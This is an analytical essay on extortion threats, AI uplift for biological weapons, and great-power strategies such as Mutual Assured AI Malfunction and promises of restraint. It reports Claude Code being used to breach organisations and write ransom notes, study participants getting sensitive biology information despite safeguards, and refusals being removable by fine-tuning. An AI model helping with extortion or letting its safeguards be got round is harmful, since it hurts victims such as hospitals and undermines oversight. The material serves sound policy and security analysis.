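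| North Carolina, 1979 | A vial of stolen uranium | Arrested | $100,000 | To return the uranium |
| Lake Tahoe, 1980 | A real bomb | Convicted | $3 million | To explain how to move the bomb |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | None offered | Leaders arrested | None | None |
| Data theft using Claude, 2025 | Lists and samples of stolen files | Anonymous email and cryptocurrency | $75,000 to over $500,000 | To delete the files |

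Convincing proof of a threat often makes the extortionist's arrest more likely. The vial showed that the uranium was real, but it also led investigators to look for a thief inside the plant. A sample of a dangerous pathogen would help a government trace its makers and start work on a treatment.

A weapon of mass harm increases what a government might concede, but also how hard it will try to find the extortionist. Political demands are especially difficult for a group to enforce. A government can promise to change a policy and then change it back once the police have found the weapon, so the group would do better to ask for something irreversible, such as cash or the release of prisoners. The government also has to consider that giving in may encourage further threats.

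A group's promise to stop is less credible than a state's, because most groups have no reputation to protect and may not exist in a year. The Lake Tahoe bomber's promise was more credible than most, because he could not have used the bomb again once the casino had moved it. A group that knows how to make a pathogen, however, could make more after handing over its stock.

### Extortion with AI tools

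Criminals who steal data can meet more of these conditions, and some now use AI to do it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude to break into networks, sort the stolen files and study the victims' finances to set the ransom. Claude also wrote the ransom notes, which threatened to publish the data unless victims paid within 48 to 72 hours. The report puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one place, but says in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It does not report any payments.

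The notes included an offer of samples as proof and a promise to delete the data after payment. Victims could not check that promise, and some had good reason to doubt it. The plans Claude drew up for profiting from the theft included selling the data to other criminals and extorting the individuals named in it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes larger operations. A Russian-speaking criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, through extortion or sale. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another breach they reached thousands of customer organisations. They also published one technology company's data online to pressure it to pay. Anthropic does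 not say how much the ShinyHunters affiliates demanded.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with its own models, so the cases cannot show how common AI-assisted extortion is. The criminals used familiar techniques, and humans still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. According to Anthropic, AI mostly lowered the cost of each attack and left the likely payoff unchanged.

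Cheaper attacks can produce many more victims, even if victims are no more willing to pay. Suppose one victim in 20 pays $100,000, so an attack brings in $5,000 on average. If breaking in takes $10,000 worth of skilled labour, attacks lose money. If AI cuts that cost to $1,000, they become profitable. This favours many modest demands on hospitals and local authorities over one enormous demand on a national government.

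The Russian-speaking criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. A group that succeeded could briefly share a first mover's advantage without building a model itself.

### Which conditions AI changes

AI helps criminals most with avoiding arrest. One person can now run an operation that used to take a team, so fewer accomplices might talk or make mistakes. But criminals can still be careless, as one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate was when he left his server's address and several passwords exposed. A company may also notice criminals using its model, though they can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

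AI makes it harder for anyone threatening physical harm to prove that they can carry out the threat. A chatbot can write a technically competent letter in original wording, so NEST's old tests would reveal much less about whether the writer had a weapon. This helps hoaxers at first. But once governments know that anyone can produce such a letter, they have less reason to believe any letter, and a group with a real weapon would have to send a sample or use the weapon to be believed.

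AI does little to help meet the other two conditions. It can work out how much a victim can afford, but it cannot make a political concession easier to grant or harder to reverse, and it cannot show that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file.

### Evidence on AI and biological weapons

A group must have a weapon before it can use one for extortion. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI gives novices "uplift", meaning the ability to do things they could not do with the internet alone.

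*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test, which found little evidence that AI helps novices. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, though the AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.7 to 2.6, includes no benefit.

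AI helped novices substantially with computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

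*ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight models as agents, which use software tools by themselves, and found that they also matched or exceeded human experts at using biological software and programming laboratory robots. The test did not measure whether a malicious beginner could turn the models' work into a weapon.

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts of Hong and colleagues' trial and found that bad advice was also part of the problem. In one task, 29 people in the AI group used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The original analysis implied that 56 had got through the planning stage, which they could do entirely on a computer. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been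 as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent. The 29 may have been more able than the others, so a good plan would not necessarily have helped everyone as much.

Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about current AI. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that it was never safe to rely on inexperience in the laboratory. Newer evidence is still thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether an early version of the company's model helped novices with planning more than Kimi K3 did, but the trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistically significant results. In October AISI found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a whole design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could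 Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on an online forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. Aum's case supports this view, since the group already had scientists and laboratories and might have gained a lot from an adviser that spotted its errors. The real cases also seem to involve experts. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's 2026 findings on biological misuse before publication, thought they showed state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models (The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). States have laboratories and staff, so these cases are not evidence that a small group could do the same.

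### Many defenders and few attackers

If many people can get the same AI, the well-meaning ones will greatly outnumber the criminals. In cyber-security this could favour defenders, because one patch can protect everyone who uses a program. Suppose 500 defenders and five attackers, all with equally good AI, search the same software. The defenders will find about 99 percent of the flaws first. But if there are 1,000 flaws, the attackers will still find about ten first, and some users will be slow to install the patches.

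Defenders have less of an advantage when they try to recognise malicious software than when they repair the flaws it uses. An attacker with AI can change a program's appearance as often as necessary, but this does not reopen a repaired flaw. Anthropic describes Russian spies whose AI agents rewrote any tool that security products detected.

Outnumbering attackers helps defenders much less in biology than in software. However many laboratories they have, defenders cannot find the weaknesses in human immunity and fix them with an update. A vaccine takes months or years to develop, test and distribute, and a contagious disease spreads in the meantime without further help from the attacker. Searching for the worst possible pathogen, as defenders search for software flaws, could also give an attacker the design. But an attacker must do physical work that suppliers and police may notice, and clean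 indoor air and good masks protect people against many diseases, including unidentified ones.

A contagious pathogen is a poor tool for blackmail for the same reasons it is so dangerous. Once it is released, the group cannot stop it from spreading even if the victim pays, and it may infect the group's own members and supporters. Stolen data is a much better tool for criminals who want money, and a cult that wants the world to end has no use for a ransom.

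## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

A criminal group is hard to deter because it has no territory to lose, but a state that wants superintelligence needs huge data centres, which a rival can threaten to wreck. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using that threat to keep the peace between great powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that many people credit with preventing nuclear war.

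### How the proposal works

The proposal starts from the same fear that drives state B to attack in the commitment problem example, but here the new weapon is superintelligence. Rivals would also be in danger if the state building it lost control of it, so they have reason to fear the project whether or not it goes to plan. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that even the state's allies would be alarmed.

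Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that great powers will disable a rival's project rather than wait for it to succeed. If every state expects this, none should try to get far ahead. The sabotage would start small and get worse only if the rival carried on:

1. spying on the rival's AI projects
2. covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model
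3. open cyber-attacks
4. physical attacks on data centres
5. wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists two advantages of such a ladder: the target has several chances to back down, and the attacker can find out whether the milder steps are enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make the standoff safer. States would tell each other which projects they would attack, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They would allow inspections, so that no state attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. They would avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would last for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

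### A forecast and a recommendation

The proposal forecasts that states will sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival a monopoly, because they can and have strong reasons to. It also recommends that governments keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, even if technology makes them easier to hide or protect. Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper blurred the forecast and the recommendation. Both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, but were not speaking for it. An unsigned comment below their article, written as if by one of the paper's authors, agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

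A government could accept the forecast but reject the recommendation, and instead protect its data centres and threaten anyone who attacks them. The forecast is also unproven. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China yet seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat in AI. But the idea has gained ground in Washington. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the CNAS study of AGI discusses what the United States could do if China reached AGI first, from cyber-sabotage to bombing data centres. MAIM predicts this behaviour, though so far it is only a think tank's advice.

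Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later roughly estimated how likely this forecast is, with the United States ahead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would set American AI back six months or more. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington would give way to avoid a world war. The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

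The same figures, which are one analyst's guesses, imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to give way. If they are right, MAIM would produce two open confrontations between nuclear powers for every three successes.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from MAD on most of the points that made nuclear deterrence stable.

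| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The attacker's cities | The rival's AI projects at first, and perhaps more later |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What evidence it acts on | Missiles in flight, or explosions | An estimate of what a rival's research will produce |
| Whether the damage lasts | For generations | Probably for months or a few years |
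| What keeps the peace | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay vulnerable |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and a counter-attack that is almost certain to succeed. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they drew the parallel with mutual assured destruction only to explain the idea. They argue that MAIM relies on attacking first, so it doesn't matter whether a state could strike back after being hit, or whether the victim learns who sabotaged it.

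That is a fair answer about attribution, but it removes the condition that made MAD relatively calm. Mazarr points out that MAD rested on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes a first strike part of the system. A leader who is unsure what the enemy is doing can safely wait under MAD, but may lose for good by waiting under MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison looked better when they wrote in September 2025 than it does now, after a second war with Iran and with its uranium unaccounted for. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

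In Schelling's terms, MAIM is deterrence only until a rival starts a forbidden project. After that, the threat has to make the rival stop, which Schelling called compellence and which usually fails. The rival would also need assurance that the state making the threat was not racing in secret and would not follow with another demand.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest parts of a rival's AI programme to watch, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they reveal little about improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than leading American models cost.

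A government could misjudge a rival's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. States would have reason to spread false information about their progress, and spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its work.

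False alarms could outnumber real ones. If there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is running a forbidden project, and spies detect such a project 90 percent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none, only about one alarm in three is real. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, about five alarms in six would be real.

Inspections are therefore central to the proposal, but MIRI considers the argument for them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a threat to attack any project that crosses a line is not credible if only inspections can reveal the crossing. To get inspectors in, the state that is behind might have to threaten the leader with something unrelated to AI, which the leader would have reason to resist as blackmail.

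Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think that without MAIM, states would attack each other's projects with no rules at all. This reply depends on the assumption that states would attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a preventive war over AI is unlikely, encouraging governments to prepare sabotage and watch for reasons to use it could create a danger that was mostly absent.

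### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human help, as the main red line. They chose it because it could turn a small lead into a huge one. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. If a recursion made AI research run at ten times its normal speed, a six-month lead would amount to five years of ordinary progress.

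Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering. This is arguably already an early stage of the process that MAIM is meant to stop.

A state could speed up its research many times over without crossing the line into full autonomy. If AI did half of all research tasks almost instantly, the half left to humans would limit the speed-up to a factor of two. If AI did 95 percent, research could go 20 times as fast, as long as computing power kept up. A few people would still be involved, so the government could truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

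MIRI adds that the line comes very late. An AI system that writes ordinary software may be only a short step from one that can disable a nuclear arsenal, which would leave rivals little time to notice and respond. MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because these activities are much easier to see. That would mean forgoing some of the benefits of AI for longer, and the United States and China are both already far past any such line.

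In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack on vital infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive, but no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. If verbal warnings fail, the first small acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

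Ambiguity can probably deter, but the power grid is an easy case because everyone would know that it had failed. With AI, a government could be unsure both where the line is and whether its rival has crossed it. If nobody claims responsibility for sabotaging a training run, the rival might blame faulty equipment, as Iran seems to have done with Stuxnet, and not recognise the sabotage as a warning.

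### Whether sabotage would achieve enough

A threat to sabotage a project has little force if the state would lose just as much by complying. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. It may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

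For example, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth 0, and a failed attempt leaves it 10 worse off. The state should then expect to gain by continuing unless sabotage would work more than 91 percent of the time (100/110). If the saboteur also threatened other harm, so that failure left the state 100 worse off, a 50 percent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter it. This is why MIRI fears that MAIM would shift from blocking AI projects to punishing whole countries, which is more likely to lead to war.

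Sabotage probably cannot reach 91 percent. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from the last good copy. An algorithm survives the destruction of the building where it was invented, and a trained model can be stored in several places. In war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. A country that is adding chips quickly would also recover within months from a single attack on its data centres, according to the model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*.

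Hendrycks and Khoja have a better case on hardware. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, and a determined state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. AI researchers that exist only as software still need computers, so fewer computers would slow research. Protecting all of this would also take money and time away from the race.

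They also set a lower standard for success than the March paper seemed to. MAIM would still be useful, they say, if it slowed a determined rival, pushed it towards safer methods than a recursion, or revealed its intentions. Critics were still answering this version in 2026. A delay is valuable if the saboteur uses it to catch up or negotiate. But a rival that ignored every warning would leave the saboteur to choose between giving in and launching a much larger attack, which is the crisis MAIM was meant to prevent.

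The milder steps on the ladder may also stop working. Companies can train models across several sites, and *Against racing to AGI* expects better AI surveillance to make covert sabotage harder. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking, only missiles would be left, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. The state with the best AI would probably also have the best help repairing its software, as Project Glasswing's members did in 2026, so cyber-attacks may be least effective against the state its rivals most want to stop. Rivals could also turn to theft, which the unsigned comment counts as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between them and the leader, but this works only while the leader's security is poor.

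### What the victim might do

The American policy on cyber-attacks that Hendrycks and Khoja cite also counts against their argument. Wildeford and Delaney point to a version of it in the 2018 nuclear posture review, the government's official statement of nuclear policy. If the threat of a nuclear response deters China from attacking the American power grid, it may also deter China from attacking American data centres. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

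Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation does not answer this objection. It shows that a saboteur need not be able to retaliate, but the danger is that the victim will. The unsigned comment concedes that a state could plausibly escape MAIM by threatening all-out retaliation, which it calls a form of "effective hardening", though this would reduce stability.

Physical attacks would be the hardest to keep limited. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a few conventional missiles fired across the Pacific might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Placing data centres far from cities would reduce deaths and perhaps anger, but it would also make an attack easier to order.

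Writers also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja say that the state seeking dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals could treat the attempt as an act of war. Governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until attitudes change, a government that thinks it is doing ordinary research will see the first act of sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

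Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block them. That possibility gives the leader a reason to hurry and its rivals a reason to strike early, on weaker evidence.

### Leaving projects exposed or protecting them

RAND's analysts recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, spread out and defend its data centres, watch its rivals closely and keep up in AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry able to survive attacks, without slowing its progress.

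Both sides of this debate draw lessons from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that mutual vulnerability keeps rivals cautious, while the RAND analysts conclude that the peace depended on forces that could survive an attack. But a surviving nuclear missile only preserves the ability to retaliate, whereas an AI project that survives can keep improving until it gives its owner a decisive advantage. Protecting data centres removes the temptation to attack them early, but it also leaves a frightened rival with fewer mild options.

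Which policy is safer depends largely on how fast superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress in some fields far ahead of others, so that no single moment gives one state control over the rest. If so, rivals have time to adapt and little need for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could open a decisive gap within months or years. In that case, protecting the leader's data centres would help it complete the recursion, and its rivals might attack before the protection was in place.

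## Promising not to exploit a lead

Hardening data centres makes an early attack less likely to work, but it does not reduce the fear that leads a rival to consider one. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reduce that fear through what they call restraint. The United States would keep developing powerful AI but convince its rivals that it would never use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival as independent states.

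They argue that this would serve American interests, since a war with a near-equal power would badly harm the United States even if it won. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

A leader could, however, keep this promise and still use threats to extract better trade terms or a change in foreign policy, so it would ease rivals' fear of destruction more than their fear of blackmail. The promise would also have to cover private companies. When AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

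### Why a sincere promise may not last

The commitment problem arises because a state that grows stronger can break its earlier promises. Patell and Guest divide it into what they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

The power shift problem is that the promise must still hold after the state that made it has become far stronger. A government's good behavior while others can punish it is little evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Penalties that look large now may also become trivial. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a penalty equal to a tenth of national income today would equal only a hundredth of it then.

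A state's "type" here means how much its leaders would want to exploit a decisive advantage, and this can change. New leaders take office, and existing ones may become more ambitious as domination becomes possible. No official has ever held that much power, so even a leader who sincerely promises restraint may not know how he would behave, and rivals may assume that he would exploit the advantage.

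### Four kinds of costly signal

Because anyone can make a promise, scholars of international relations look for costly signals, actions that reveal a state's intentions or change what it will later want to do. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if it attacked |
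| Sunk costs | Now | None | Money already spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Installment costs | Later | None | A permanent budget for the same work |
| Reducible costs | Now | It gets the money back | A deposit with a third party |

The numbers in this example are only illustrative, since the original models use symbols. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and state B can attack first. In a war, each would lose 20. If A later exploits its advantage, B loses 100, and A gains 100 if it is aggressive but nothing if it is restrained. If A leaves B alone, both get 0. B doesn't know whether A is aggressive or restrained.

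Suppose A publicly pledges not to exploit its lead and faces a penalty of 30 for breaking the pledge. An aggressive A would still make a net gain of 70 by breaking it, so B has no reason to trust the pledge. To deter an aggressive A, the penalty would have to be at least 100. Both kinds of A would then leave B alone, though B still would not know which kind it faced, because an aggressive A would also rather make the pledge than suffer an attack.

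A state that broke a promise not to exploit its lead probably wouldn't suffer much from the damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments might want to punish the United States but no longer be able to.

Sunk costs work even less well. If A spends 15 now, the money is gone whatever A does later, so an aggressive A still gains 100 by exploiting its advantage. The spending also doesn't show that A is restrained. A restrained A would spend up to 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive A would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate B. Any amount too high for an aggressive A would therefore be too high for a restrained A as well. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

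A reducible cost can work if it is large enough. If A hands over a deposit of 100 and gets it back only by leaving B alone, an aggressive A gains nothing by attacking. The deposit has to be as large as the penalty for breaking a pledge, but it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish A.

The type shift problem adds another condition. Suppose B is convinced that A's present leaders are restrained, but sees a probability *p* that they will be replaced by leaders who would exploit the advantage. B's expected loss from waiting is then *p* × 100, and it loses 20 by attacking, so it waits only if *p* is at most 20 percent. A rival of the United States looking ahead to the next presidential election might well put *p* above 20 percent.

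That calculation assumes no penalty would stop the new leaders. A deposit of 100 would stop leaders who valued domination at 100, whenever they took office, but not leaders who valued it at 200.

### Taking away the option

A state could avoid these difficulties by making it impossible, or nearly so, to exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. If the guarantee worked, how much the state stood to gain and the character of its future leaders would no longer matter. For example, American AI systems might lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or might refuse to use them against other countries, whoever gave the order.

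Leaving dangerous abilities out of a model is difficult because they can emerge from general progress, as Claude Mythos's hacking ability did. Refusals are unreliable because users often find ways around them. Anyone with a model's weights can also quite cheaply train it to stop refusing, and the American government could probably obtain the weights of any American model.

Rivals would have to verify that the American systems they could see were safe and that no others existed. To rule out a secret system, they might have to track much of the computing power in the United States, which would mean intrusive inspections. The United States would worry that inspectors might learn how to build better AI.

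Even an AI that refused all military work could help invent a sensor or material that engineers later put in a weapon. Blocking every such invention would prevent a lot of civilian science.

The guarantee would also have to carry over from one generation of AI to the next, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Each system would have to refuse to help build one that lacked the guarantee. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and it might be unwise to try. Developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a system that protected its own rules from change could make that harder. Someone with worse intentions could also use the same technique to make bad rules permanent.

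### What a government could start on now

Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their AI to behave and that guide its training. The principle would not be new, since the United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China.

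The rule would be easy to remove, but the government could make its removal harder to hide. It could require a public process for changing the specification, have auditors record every removal, and let very few people use the altered models. A president who wanted to attack would then need the cooperation of more officials, some of whom might object or talk to the press. Foreign governments still couldn't see which version the American military was running, so these measures would probably reassure them only a little.

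Hardware could enforce some limits more firmly. Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms on AI chips that would restrict how the chips could be used. The technology may take several years to develop, and it would not prevent harmless research from later helping weapons designers.

Changes to war powers need no new technology. The American constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents often order limited attacks without asking Congress. By law they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue. Government lawyers have argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" under that law, and that strikes on Syria in 2018 were not a war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration held that its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites did not need Congress's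 approval, though some members of Congress disagreed.

A duty to consult Congress first would give opponents of an attack a chance to stop it, or at least to make it politically damaging. But the duty would apply only if its wording covered the attack. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled attack on a rival's command systems might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and take an hour.

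The rules on covert action matter more for a weapon whose use a government can deny. A president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members, or tell the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that phrase means. Congress could set a firm deadline and require the president to notify the armed services and foreign affairs committees too.

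These reforms would cost little, but a later Congress could repeal them, and Congress might support an attack anyway. They could even alarm rivals, who might conclude from a sudden tightening of US control over secret AI-derived weapons that the United States was about to have some. Regular diplomacy could help, because officials could explain the changes and each new administration could renew the promise.

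### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also discuss three schemes that are more speculative. In the first, the United States would place a deposit in escrow and lose it if it broke its promise. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack. They therefore suggest depositing something the United States could keep using, such as a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A very powerful United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival.

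Data centres abroad are exposed to other enemies too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf show that a third country could destroy the deposit even if the United States kept its word. Even without such attacks, the deposit would have to be worth as much as world domination.

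The second scheme is active shields, the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need proof that the restrictions were real and covered most of the American arsenal. The sensors that detect attacks would also have to be impossible to fool, because the owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

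A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would need only to detect its location. The locks that prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they restrain individual officers, not the state that owns the weapons.

Under the third scheme, automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would trigger the loss of important American assets, for example through a power cut to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. If one party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A false alarm in the AI scheme could be disastrous, and a rival might forge the evidence just before launching its own attack. A heavier penalty would therefore require a more reliable trigger.

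Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree now to give up so much sovereignty, and they are not sure it should. They include these schemes in case the danger of a preventive war becomes severe enough to justify them.

### When rivals might believe it

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it hard to make a promise of restraint credible if rivals were confident that it would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it against them, though a great deal of political effort and some technical breakthroughs might make it possible. They are more hopeful about the case they consider realistic, in which rivals are unsure of both. The promise would then only have to keep the perceived danger below the level at which a rival would attack.

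In the numerical example, B attacks if it puts the chance of exploitation above 20 percent. If B is sure that A will gain the advantage, it holds off only if it is at least 80 percent confident that A won't exploit that advantage. If B sees only a 40 percent chance that A will gain the advantage, 50 percent confidence is enough. A's promise also doesn't have to last forever if B expects to catch up.

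This is a good case for modest measures, but they would become less useful as the advantage came closer. Better AI would remove the rival's doubts that the United States could dominate it, so the rival would need stronger evidence that the United States wouldn't. A government that relied on rivals' uncertainty would need stronger measures ready before that uncertainty disappeared, and the strongest ones depend on technology that doesn't yet exist.

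Patell and Guest also warn that the United States might expose itself to blackmail by showing that it can make binding commitments. Rivals could demand promises that go far beyond respect for their sovereignty and threaten to attack if they don't get them.

### The Rideout strategy

The AGI Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller does not require rivals to believe in American good intentions. The United States would make its AI industry able to survive attacks, and would develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. The strategy would therefore also be useful if another country reached AGI first.

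*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an unsigned review on a blog, adds that the plan includes two new government bodies. A National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would help the government respond quickly.

A simple model by another RAND researcher shows why resilience might help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but if the two sides play only once, both choose sabotage.

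Suppose a state gains 5 from slowing a rival and loses 2 by carrying out the sabotage, so sabotage is worthwhile. If the rival's backup copies and spare computers reduce the effect by 80 percent, the state gains only 1 and still loses 2. Sabotage is then no longer worthwhile, even if neither side trusts the other.

Mazarr would extend resilience to the whole of society, with much better cyber-security, training for the public, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed. He also wants the United States to be able to retaliate in many different ways, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

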